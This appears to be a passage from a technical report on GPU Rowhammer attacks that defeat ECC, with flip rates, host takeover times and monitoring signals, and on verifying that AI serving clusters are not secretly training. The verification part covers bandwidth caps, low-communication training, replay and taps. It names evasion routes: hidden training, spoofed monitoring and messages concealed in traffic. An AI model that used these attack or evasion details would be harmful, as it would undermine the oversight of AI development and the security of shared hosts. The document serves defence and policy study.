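All of these attacks depended on error-correcting code (ECC) being off. ECC stores extra check bits with the data. The version on NVIDIA's workstation cards can correct one flipped bit in a block and detect two.

A small code of the same type has four data bits and four check bits. Only 16 of the 256 possible eight-bit patterns are valid, and any two valid patterns differ in at least four places. Two of them are 00000000 and 00001111. Suppose the memory stores 00000000:

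| Flipped bits | Pattern read back | Nearest valid patterns | What ECC does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00000001 | 00000000, one flip away | Restores the right data |
| 2 | 00000011 | Four patterns, each two flips away | Reports an error it can't correct |
| 3 | 00000111 | 00001111, one flip away | "Corrects" the data to 00001111 |

With three flips, ECC adds a fourth wrong bit and records a successful correction. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

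NVIDIA doesn't publish its code, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, infer from experiments that each block is 16 bytes. Two or three flips therefore have to land in the same 16 bytes to defeat it. Earlier attacks produced too few flips for that to be likely. GPUThor hammers a row up to 6.6 times as intensely as GPUHammer, and with ECC off it produced 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte. The researchers tested four banks on each card:

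| Card | Flips per GB | Blocks with two flips | Blocks with three flips | Time to take over the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 | 0.6 minutes |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 | 1.1 minutes |

The roughly 189,000 flips included 387 double flips and 2 triple flips. ECC could have corrected more than 99% of the flips, but an attacker may need only one that it can't correct.

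The A6000 was the only card the researchers could test with ECC on, because the company renting them the other three didn't let them enable it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports takeovers with ECC on for all four cards and describes the 387 double flips as ECC-on results, but the paper supports neither statement.

On the A6000, hammering four banks caused 94 uncorrectable errors, about one per hour, and one silent corruption. An uncorrectable error on this card ends every job and forces a reset. If recovery takes 18 minutes, an attacker could keep the GPU out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. The researchers estimate that the errors would come every 20 minutes on the A5000.

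Uncorrectable errors are also a security problem. ECC detects the damage, but programs on the GPU can keep using the damaged data for about 10 milliseconds before the driver stops them. That was long enough to take over a host with its IOMMU off, and 26 of the 94 errors were in positions suitable for this attack.

The silent corruption was more powerful because nothing crashed. The researchers combined it with GPUBreach's driver flaw to gain administrator access to the host while both ECC and the IOMMU were on. Preparation took four days, and the attack took less than two minutes. The result shows that operators can't rely on those two protections alone. It comes from one corruption on one card, so it doesn't show how many other A6000s would produce one.

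### Which GPUs are at risk

All the real flips in these studies were on NVIDIA cards from the 2020 Ampere generation with GDDR6 memory. However, GPUThor found no flips on two other Ampere cards: an A10, which also uses GDDR6, and an A30, a data center GPU with HBM, the stacked memory that large AI accelerators use. It also found none on the newer L4 and L40, and Hu and colleagues found none on eight RTX 6000 Ada cards.

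These negative results are encouraging but limited. Lin and colleagues tested only 1 GB of memory on each resistant GPU model, using attack patterns developed for other cards. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study that flipped bits in HBM2 chips, so HBM isn't immune in principle. The H100's HBM3 and the B200's HBM3e have additional error correction inside the memory chips, but *GPUThor* cites an attack that defeated similar correction in DDR5, the memory used in current servers.

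The researchers report no bit flips on an A100, although some news reports suggest that it is vulnerable. They argue only that the A100 uses the same class of ECC, which wouldn't stop a takeover if an attacker could cause triple flips there.

None of these studies tested attacks across MIG instances either, and *GPUBreach* lists the protection offered by both MIG and confidential computing as unknown. MIG should prevent direct damage, because each instance has its own memory channels and Rowhammer acts between rows in the same bank. But an attacker might flip bits in its own instance's page tables, and it isn't clear whether the hardware would then block access to other instances' memory. Confidential computing doesn't remove this uncertainty, because it leaves data in GPU memory unencrypted.

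### NVIDIA's advice and the cost of ECC

In July 2025, after *GPUHammer*, NVIDIA advised customers to turn on ECC. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs with error correction inside their memory chips use it automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, but on older cards the administrator has to check the setting.

OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for researchers, summarized for its members the broader advice NVIDIA issued in August 2026. A driver update alone can't fully solve the problem. NVIDIA advises operators to combine ECC with a working IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review which workloads share a GPU. It also recommends data center GPUs where security matters more.

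NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. Operators are safer assuming that it only limits the route, because the IOMMU would have stopped the takeovers that used uncorrectable errors but didn't stop the one that used silent corruption.

AMD states in its security bulletin *GPUHammer* (2025) that ECC on its GDDR6 cards will detect corruption and either fix or report it. That holds for one or two flips, but this type of code can miss three. The bulletin also lists products with GDDR6 memory, but none of the attacks described here used an AMD card, so the listed products aren't known to be vulnerable.

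On cards like the A6000, ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 GB of 48. Hu and colleagues cite slowdowns of 3% to 10% and a loss of up to 12% of memory bandwidth. This overhead is why ECC is off by default on such cards, and *GPUBreach* reports that two cloud companies rented them out that way. ECC is worth enabling on any card that runs code from outside the company. In *GPUBreach*, a takeover took about a minute without ECC but days with it, and the slower attack caused many errors that an operator could have noticed.

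Complete protection needs new hardware. Future memory could count how often a program opens each row and refresh the neighboring rows before their bits flip. GPUs could also store a cryptographic check with each page table entry and reject any entry that had been altered. In the meantime, operators should assume that attackers have working code, because the GPUThor attack code was scheduled for release on November 15, 2026.

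### What error counters show

GPUs count the errors that ECC corrects. GPUThor caused about 1,500 flips an hour on the A6000 with ECC off, so a full-strength attack with ECC on should raise the count quickly. A patient attacker can hammer more gently, which raises the count more slowly. The counter also becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stops increasing, so monitoring software should record the count every few minutes and raise an alarm at the first sharp rise.

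An attacker can also use these numbers, because ordinary users can read the counter and see when an attempt has flipped a bit. Hiding the counter would help only a little, because the attacker's program can also detect a correction by timing itself. In *GPUThor*, a correction lengthened the program's running time from 4.5 to 7.6 milliseconds.

Row remapping provides a second signal. After an uncorrectable error, the GPU replaces the damaged row with a spare. Each bank has eight spares. If a bank needs a ninth, the GPU sets a failure flag, and NVIDIA's *RMA Policy* allows the owner to request a replacement GPU once a diagnostic tool confirms the fault. GPUThor triggered the flag on the A6000 within 18 hours. With no spare left, the damaged row stays in use, so an attacker can cause the same error repeatedly.

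Facebook Research's *row_remap*, part of a set of health checks for GPU clusters, automatically looks for row remaps that have failed or are waiting for a reset. Ordinary memory faults produce the same signals, so an alarm doesn't prove an attack. If the errors stop when one tenant leaves and return when it comes back, the operator should suspect that tenant's code. If they continue no matter who is using the card, the memory is probably failing.

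Neither signal reliably reveals silent corruption. ECC counts it as a successful correction, and the GPU doesn't remap the row. The operator should therefore run a fixed set of test prompts on the deployed model at regular intervals and compare the answers with earlier ones. The signature check in the release path can't replace this test, because it examines the weights only before they reach the GPU. Checking the weights again later would still miss a changed instruction in the math library.

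### When to stop sharing a card

Giving each tenant a whole card keeps one tenant's bit flips away from another's GPU data. It doesn't protect the host if the tenant runs in a container, because GPUBreach needs only one user and a driver that runs on the host. A tenant whose code the operator doesn't trust therefore needs its own card and its own virtual machine with a separate driver.

| Situation | What the operator should do |
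|---|---|
| A card on which researchers have flipped bits, with tenants who don't trust each other | Stop sharing it, even with ECC on |
| ECC is off and the provider won't turn it on | Run only the company's own trusted code |
| A data center GPU with HBM, time-sliced or under MPS | Share it only among one team's jobs |
| A data center GPU with HBM, divided by MIG | Share it for ordinary work, but keep unreleased weights on a whole GPU |
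| A sharp rise in corrected errors | Pause sharing and find the cause |
| A failed row remap | Take the card out of service |

The time-slicing and MPS advice would apply even without Rowhammer, because of the weaknesses described earlier.

On the example server, GPU Rowhammer adds little to the risk. The B200s use HBM, and the plan already assumes that an attacker may control the serving virtual machine and its GPU driver, so a successful attack on GPU 0 would give that attacker nothing new.

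The host's own memory deserves more attention, because customers' code runs there. *ECC.fail* (Kamadan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated Rowhammer attacks on DDR4 servers with ECC memory. The company has already asked for each virtual machine to have its own CPU and the memory attached to it. This puts the serving workload and the fine-tuning job on different memory modules, so flips caused by one can't reach the other's data directly. But the hypervisor's page tables are also in the host's memory, and a flip there could undo the separation between the virtual machines. The code tool needs no GPU, so the company should move it to a server that holds no weights.

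## Showing outsiders that a serving cluster is not training

The attackers considered so far were tenants, insiders and thieves. A government may also distrust the cluster's operator, a company that controls the building, the switches and every rack. Suppose two countries agreed to stop training larger models but keep serving the ones they had. Each would want evidence that the other's serving clusters weren't secretly being used for training. Researchers use the term "verifier" for the outside party that checks the operator.

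No such agreement exists yet. But in July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* by Amodo Design, an engineering firm that builds such tools. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains why these tools are meant to detect training. Ideally, rules would ban dangerous AI development directly, but nobody understands the dangers well enough to write such rules. Scher and Thiergart therefore aim for a ban on large training runs instead, which a verifier can check.

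The example server couldn't belong to a cluster declared as serving-only, because half of it trains by day and all of it trains at night. An operator that makes this declaration gives up the savings from mixing training and serving.

### Limiting tenants and convincing outsiders

An operator can already stop a serving tenant from training across many servers by keeping the tenant's network cards out of every partition and capping its traffic in a DPU that the tenant can't reconfigure. An outsider can't rely on these settings, because the operator can reverse them after an inspection or show the inspector a false log.

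| Limit | How an operator imposes it on a tenant | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which accelerators can exchange data | Fabric partitions and switch rules | Inspected cables, and cameras to show that nobody reconnects them |
| How fast data can leave a group of accelerators | A cap in a DPU or switch | A device the outsider trusts on every link, and a search for hidden links |
| Which model runs | Signed weights and an approved server image | Replays of sampled answers |
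| Whether undeclared clusters exist | Not applicable | Supplier records, intelligence and inspections |

Attestation is a weak substitute for these checks, because the operator has the physical access that attacks such as *TEE.fail* require.

### Fixed sets and bandwidth caps

In the RAND paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) looked for technical features that could exempt chips from export controls. They proposed the "fixed set", a small group of chips that have fast links to one another but can't easily connect to any others. Scher and Thiergart later developed a related check on training that keeps fast links within each group of chips but caps the speed of traffic between groups.

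The argument for the cap is that training has to move far more data between groups than serving does. In ordinary data-parallel training, each group has to combine its gradients with the other groups' at every step. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 16-bit gradients, each group's gradients take up 140 GB (70 billion × 2 bytes). If a training step takes 10 seconds, training needs 14 GB per second. A group that produces 10,000 tokens per second for users, at 4 bytes each, sends 40 kB per second, so training needs 350,000 times as much.

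Proposed caps differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests 100 kB per second for each rack, based on Google's average traffic. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) proposes 1 MB per second for its test servers. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* recommends 125 MB per second for a 72-GPU rack, which leaves room for prompts with many images. The table applies each cap to the 70-billion-parameter example.

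| Cap | Share of the cap that serving uses | Time to send 140 GB | Slowdown of a 10-second training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kB/s | 40% | 16 days | 140,000 times |
| 1 MB/s | 4% | 39 hours | 14,000 times |
| 125 MB/s | 0.03% | 19 minutes | 110 times |

The two lower caps are probably too tight for a busy rack. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 GPUs serving DeepSeek's R1 model at full speed would need about 1.4 MB per second. A cap of 10 MB per second would leave room for that and still slow ordinary training by a factor of about 1,400.

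Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested their cap on two servers with two A100 GPUs each. Training sent 2 to 3 GB per second between the servers, while answering text requests sent about 10 kB. Image generation came closest to the cap, with bursts of 700 kB per second. Video generation sent less because each video took longer to compute.

Loading a model broke the bandwidth limit, as it would in any real cluster. At 1 MB per second, copying 140 GB of weights takes 39 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest loading weights faster through a server that the verifier trusts, which would check that the weights are on an approved list.

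The experiment supports the basic arithmetic but provides little evidence about whether monitoring would work against an operator determined to cheat. The monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". A real system would need separate hardware. They report that Amodo has built a prototype that uses DPUs to cap traffic from each tray (one server in a rack).

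### Training that communicates less

The most direct objection is that training doesn't have to exchange gradients at every step. In DiLoCo, each group trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, then shares only the overall change. If the groups in the example exchanged 140 GB every 500 steps, they would average 28 MB per second, which is below Lucid's cap. Under a cap of 1 MB per second, training would be 28 times slower instead of 14,000 times. Clymer adds that compression can shrink these exchanges about a hundredfold, which would bring them under the 1 MB cap too.

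Nobody has shown that such savings hold for the largest models, with thousands of groups training at once. But the method has moved well beyond laboratory tests. Low-communication training with 20 copies produced Covenant-72B, a model about the size of the one in this example. *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026), a news digest from Observatory Agent Phenomenology, reports that Google DeepMind trained a Gemma 4 model across four US regions at internet bandwidth. Internet links between data centers can be far faster than 1 MB per second, so that run doesn't show that training would work under the tighter caps.

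Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran DiLoCo on their servers with 500 steps between exchanges. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 MB per second, which was easy to detect. They used a basic version and did not try to hide the traffic. A hard cap of 1 MB per second would have slowed the training about twentyfold, which is less than the table above suggests. Sending 100 GB at that rate takes 28 hours, while the ordinary run's traffic figures imply that it lasted roughly an hour and a half.

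Lucid replies that DiLoCo needs each group to hold a full copy of the model and everything else that training stores. It considers a 60-trillion-parameter model, ten times the size it estimates for today's largest. Training that model would take at least 480 TB per copy, or the GPU memory of 36 racks, so the slow links between racks would have to carry traffic within every step. Lucid also proposes sending each user's request to a randomly chosen rack, which would make it hard for one rack to pass intermediate results to another. It estimates that training would need at least 350 times as many GPU-hours.

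This is a good reply for models much larger than the ones a cluster serves. It doesn't help with the 70-billion-parameter model, which needs about 1.1 TB for training, or about a twelfth of one rack's GPU memory. The 350-fold figure is also untested and comes from an appendix that Lucid generated with Anthropic's Claude. The same appendix estimates that the slowdown could fall to about 25-fold if the operator chose which racks share a router, so it recommends that auditors assign racks to routers at random.

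Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) concede in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that checks on AI chips and data centers would miss training spread across thousands of consumer devices, if such training worked well.

### Training inside one group

Large deployed models also need fast links, because they span several GPUs. The usual solution is to cap the bandwidth into and out of a group of GPUs large enough to hold the model, without limiting the links inside the group. Operators would have to change some serving methods. For example, if one group ran prefill and another ran decoding, a 10 GB KV cache would take almost three hours to cross a 1 MB per second link.

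But a group large enough to serve a big model can also train a smaller one. At the training speed Lucid assumes, a single 72-GPU rack could train a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens in about 24 days without sending anything to another rack. Fine-tuning needs even less and can fit in one server. If it produces only 200 MB of added weights, they could leave in a little over three minutes at 1 MB per second.

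Neither Lucid nor Sarbakysh and Moskvin claim to prevent training inside a group. Lucid leaves that to a later stage that would replay the cluster's work. A cap is therefore useful for enforcing a ban on training models larger than today's, but not a ban on all training. Sensors on the power supply might eventually help detect training inside a group. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements that include training hidden within declared serving, but they come from one H200 GPU, and a rack has dozens.

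### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning consists largely of generating rollouts, which is inference. Clymer argues that an operator could generate rollouts on its declared chips and compute the weight updates in a hidden data center, perhaps with 5% of its chips. Traffic on the declared cluster would then look much like serving, because most of the work there would be inference.

New weights would still have to enter the declared cluster, and useful rollouts would have to leave it. Clymer thinks the prototypes available at the time of writing would hardly slow this down. Any one of three stricter measures would probably make it impractical with current algorithms:

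| Measure | How strict it has to be |
|---|---|
| Account for the chips' computation or memory | The declared model uses more than 95% |
| Erase the servers' memory and reload only approved weights | Every few minutes |
| Replay a sample of the answers | Less than 0.01% of outgoing data can be hidden messages |

To prove that it has erased a server, an operator fills the memory with data computed from a number that the verifier supplies. The verifier then asks for the values at random positions and allows about a millisecond for each reply. Recomputing a value takes longer than that, so a server that had kept a secret model in place of the data would fail the test.

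Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* tests this method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and on a server with H200 GPUs. From these tests, Amodo estimates that wiping one tray of a current rack would take 43 minutes, or more than 24 hours if the tray contains disks. Even 43 minutes is about ten times too long for Clymer's purpose. The method also can't erase the memory that the operating system and drivers occupy.

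Clymer later became more optimistic that engineers could develop some of these measures quickly, and guesses that developers would need at least a year to work around them. AI systems that can invent new training methods might shorten that time. Since AI already does a growing share of AI research, a treaty shouldn't rely on the workarounds taking a year.

### Replaying sampled work

Replay checks what the cluster's traffic contains instead of only how much there is. It has five steps:

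1. The operator declares the model and software that it runs.
2. Network taps, which copy traffic without interrupting it, compute a hash of everything that enters or leaves. The verifier keeps the hashes and the operator keeps the data.
3. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator sends the matching data to an isolated checking cluster, which confirms that the hashes match.
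5. The checking cluster runs the declared model on the same inputs and compares the answers.

The sample can be small if cheating is common. If 1% of answers are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Clymer's stricter threshold of 0.01% would take about 30,000 checks for the same chance.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that modern serving software gives identical results when the checker knows the hardware, the software and how many requests the server processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, and recording it adds one whole number each time the model runs. Any mismatch would then count as a failure, which addresses the objection that rounding differences make exact replay impossible and so let an operator hide messages among harmless mismatches.

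The operator also has to trust the verifier's equipment not to steal its secrets. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway that works without a chip that both sides trust. A passive splitter gives the operator its own copy of the light signal that carries hashes to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that nothing else leaves. The gateway also rewrites packet headers and evens out timing, because an operator could hide messages in either. It is meant to keep the results of secret training from leaving the cluster over the network, but it doesn't stop the training itself. Guards and cameras would be needed to stop someone from carrying the results out on a disk.

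Checking the answers exposes more than hashing them, because the checking cluster needs the weights and users' prompts. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) suggests that both sides supply their own checking hardware and compare results. Caps avoid all this, which Lucid considers a major advantage. But replay provides stronger evidence, because it can show which model a cluster served. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that knowing only the split between training and inference reveals too little about whether a country is complying.

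Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps at the edge of a data center would add less than 0.01% to the facility's cost, so cost is unlikely to be the obstacle there. Taps on the faster links inside would add about 0.2% to 1.5%, and copper links are much harder to tap than optical fiber.

### Secure enclosures around chips

Secure enclosures could help detect training that stays inside a group of chips, which network checks miss. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed adding a mechanism to AI accelerators that could enforce agreed rules, including limits on training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) develops the design, in which a separate "guarantee processor" would sit with the accelerator inside a secure enclosure and could, for example, count the arithmetic operations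 that a group of chips performs.

Both countries would have to trust that processor, and Cankaya and colleagues cite research finding that no single inspection method can rule out sabotage of a chip by a highly capable adversary. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also notes that the mechanism provides no information about data centers without such chips. If only a few of these chips were available, countries could use them to test finished models instead of monitoring whole training runs.

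### What researchers have built

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that verifiers can check, now or soon, how computing is split between training and inference. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that checks on data centers are possible within a few years if countries make a serious effort, and this more cautious view fits the record so far better.

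| Proposal | Stage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-set chips | Proposal | Doesn't stop training inside the set |
| Bandwidth cap in software | Tested on four GPUs | The operator can falsify the readings |
| Bandwidth cap in DPUs | Prototype | Training that communicates less |
| Cap with random routing | Design, with a prototype planned | Smaller models, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
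| Network taps | Prototypes by Amodo and another developer, Ulyssean | Links that nobody has tapped |
| Taps with replay | Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of H200s | Protecting weights and prompts during checks |
| Gateway without shared trust | Design | Nobody has tested it against an attacker |
| Memory erasure | Tested on small systems | Too slow, especially with disks |
| Secure enclosures | Design | New hardware that both sides trust |

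Attack testing is the most urgent need, because the operators cooperated in most of these experiments. Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* cites an Amodo review that ranks such testing among the least developed parts of the field.

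A treaty signed soon would have to combine caps, taps and physical inspections, and limit its claims to large training runs. It would also need a rule for clusters that inspectors can't check. The draft treaty in *Chip Use Verification*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require owners to switch these clusters off and inspectors to confirm that they stay off.
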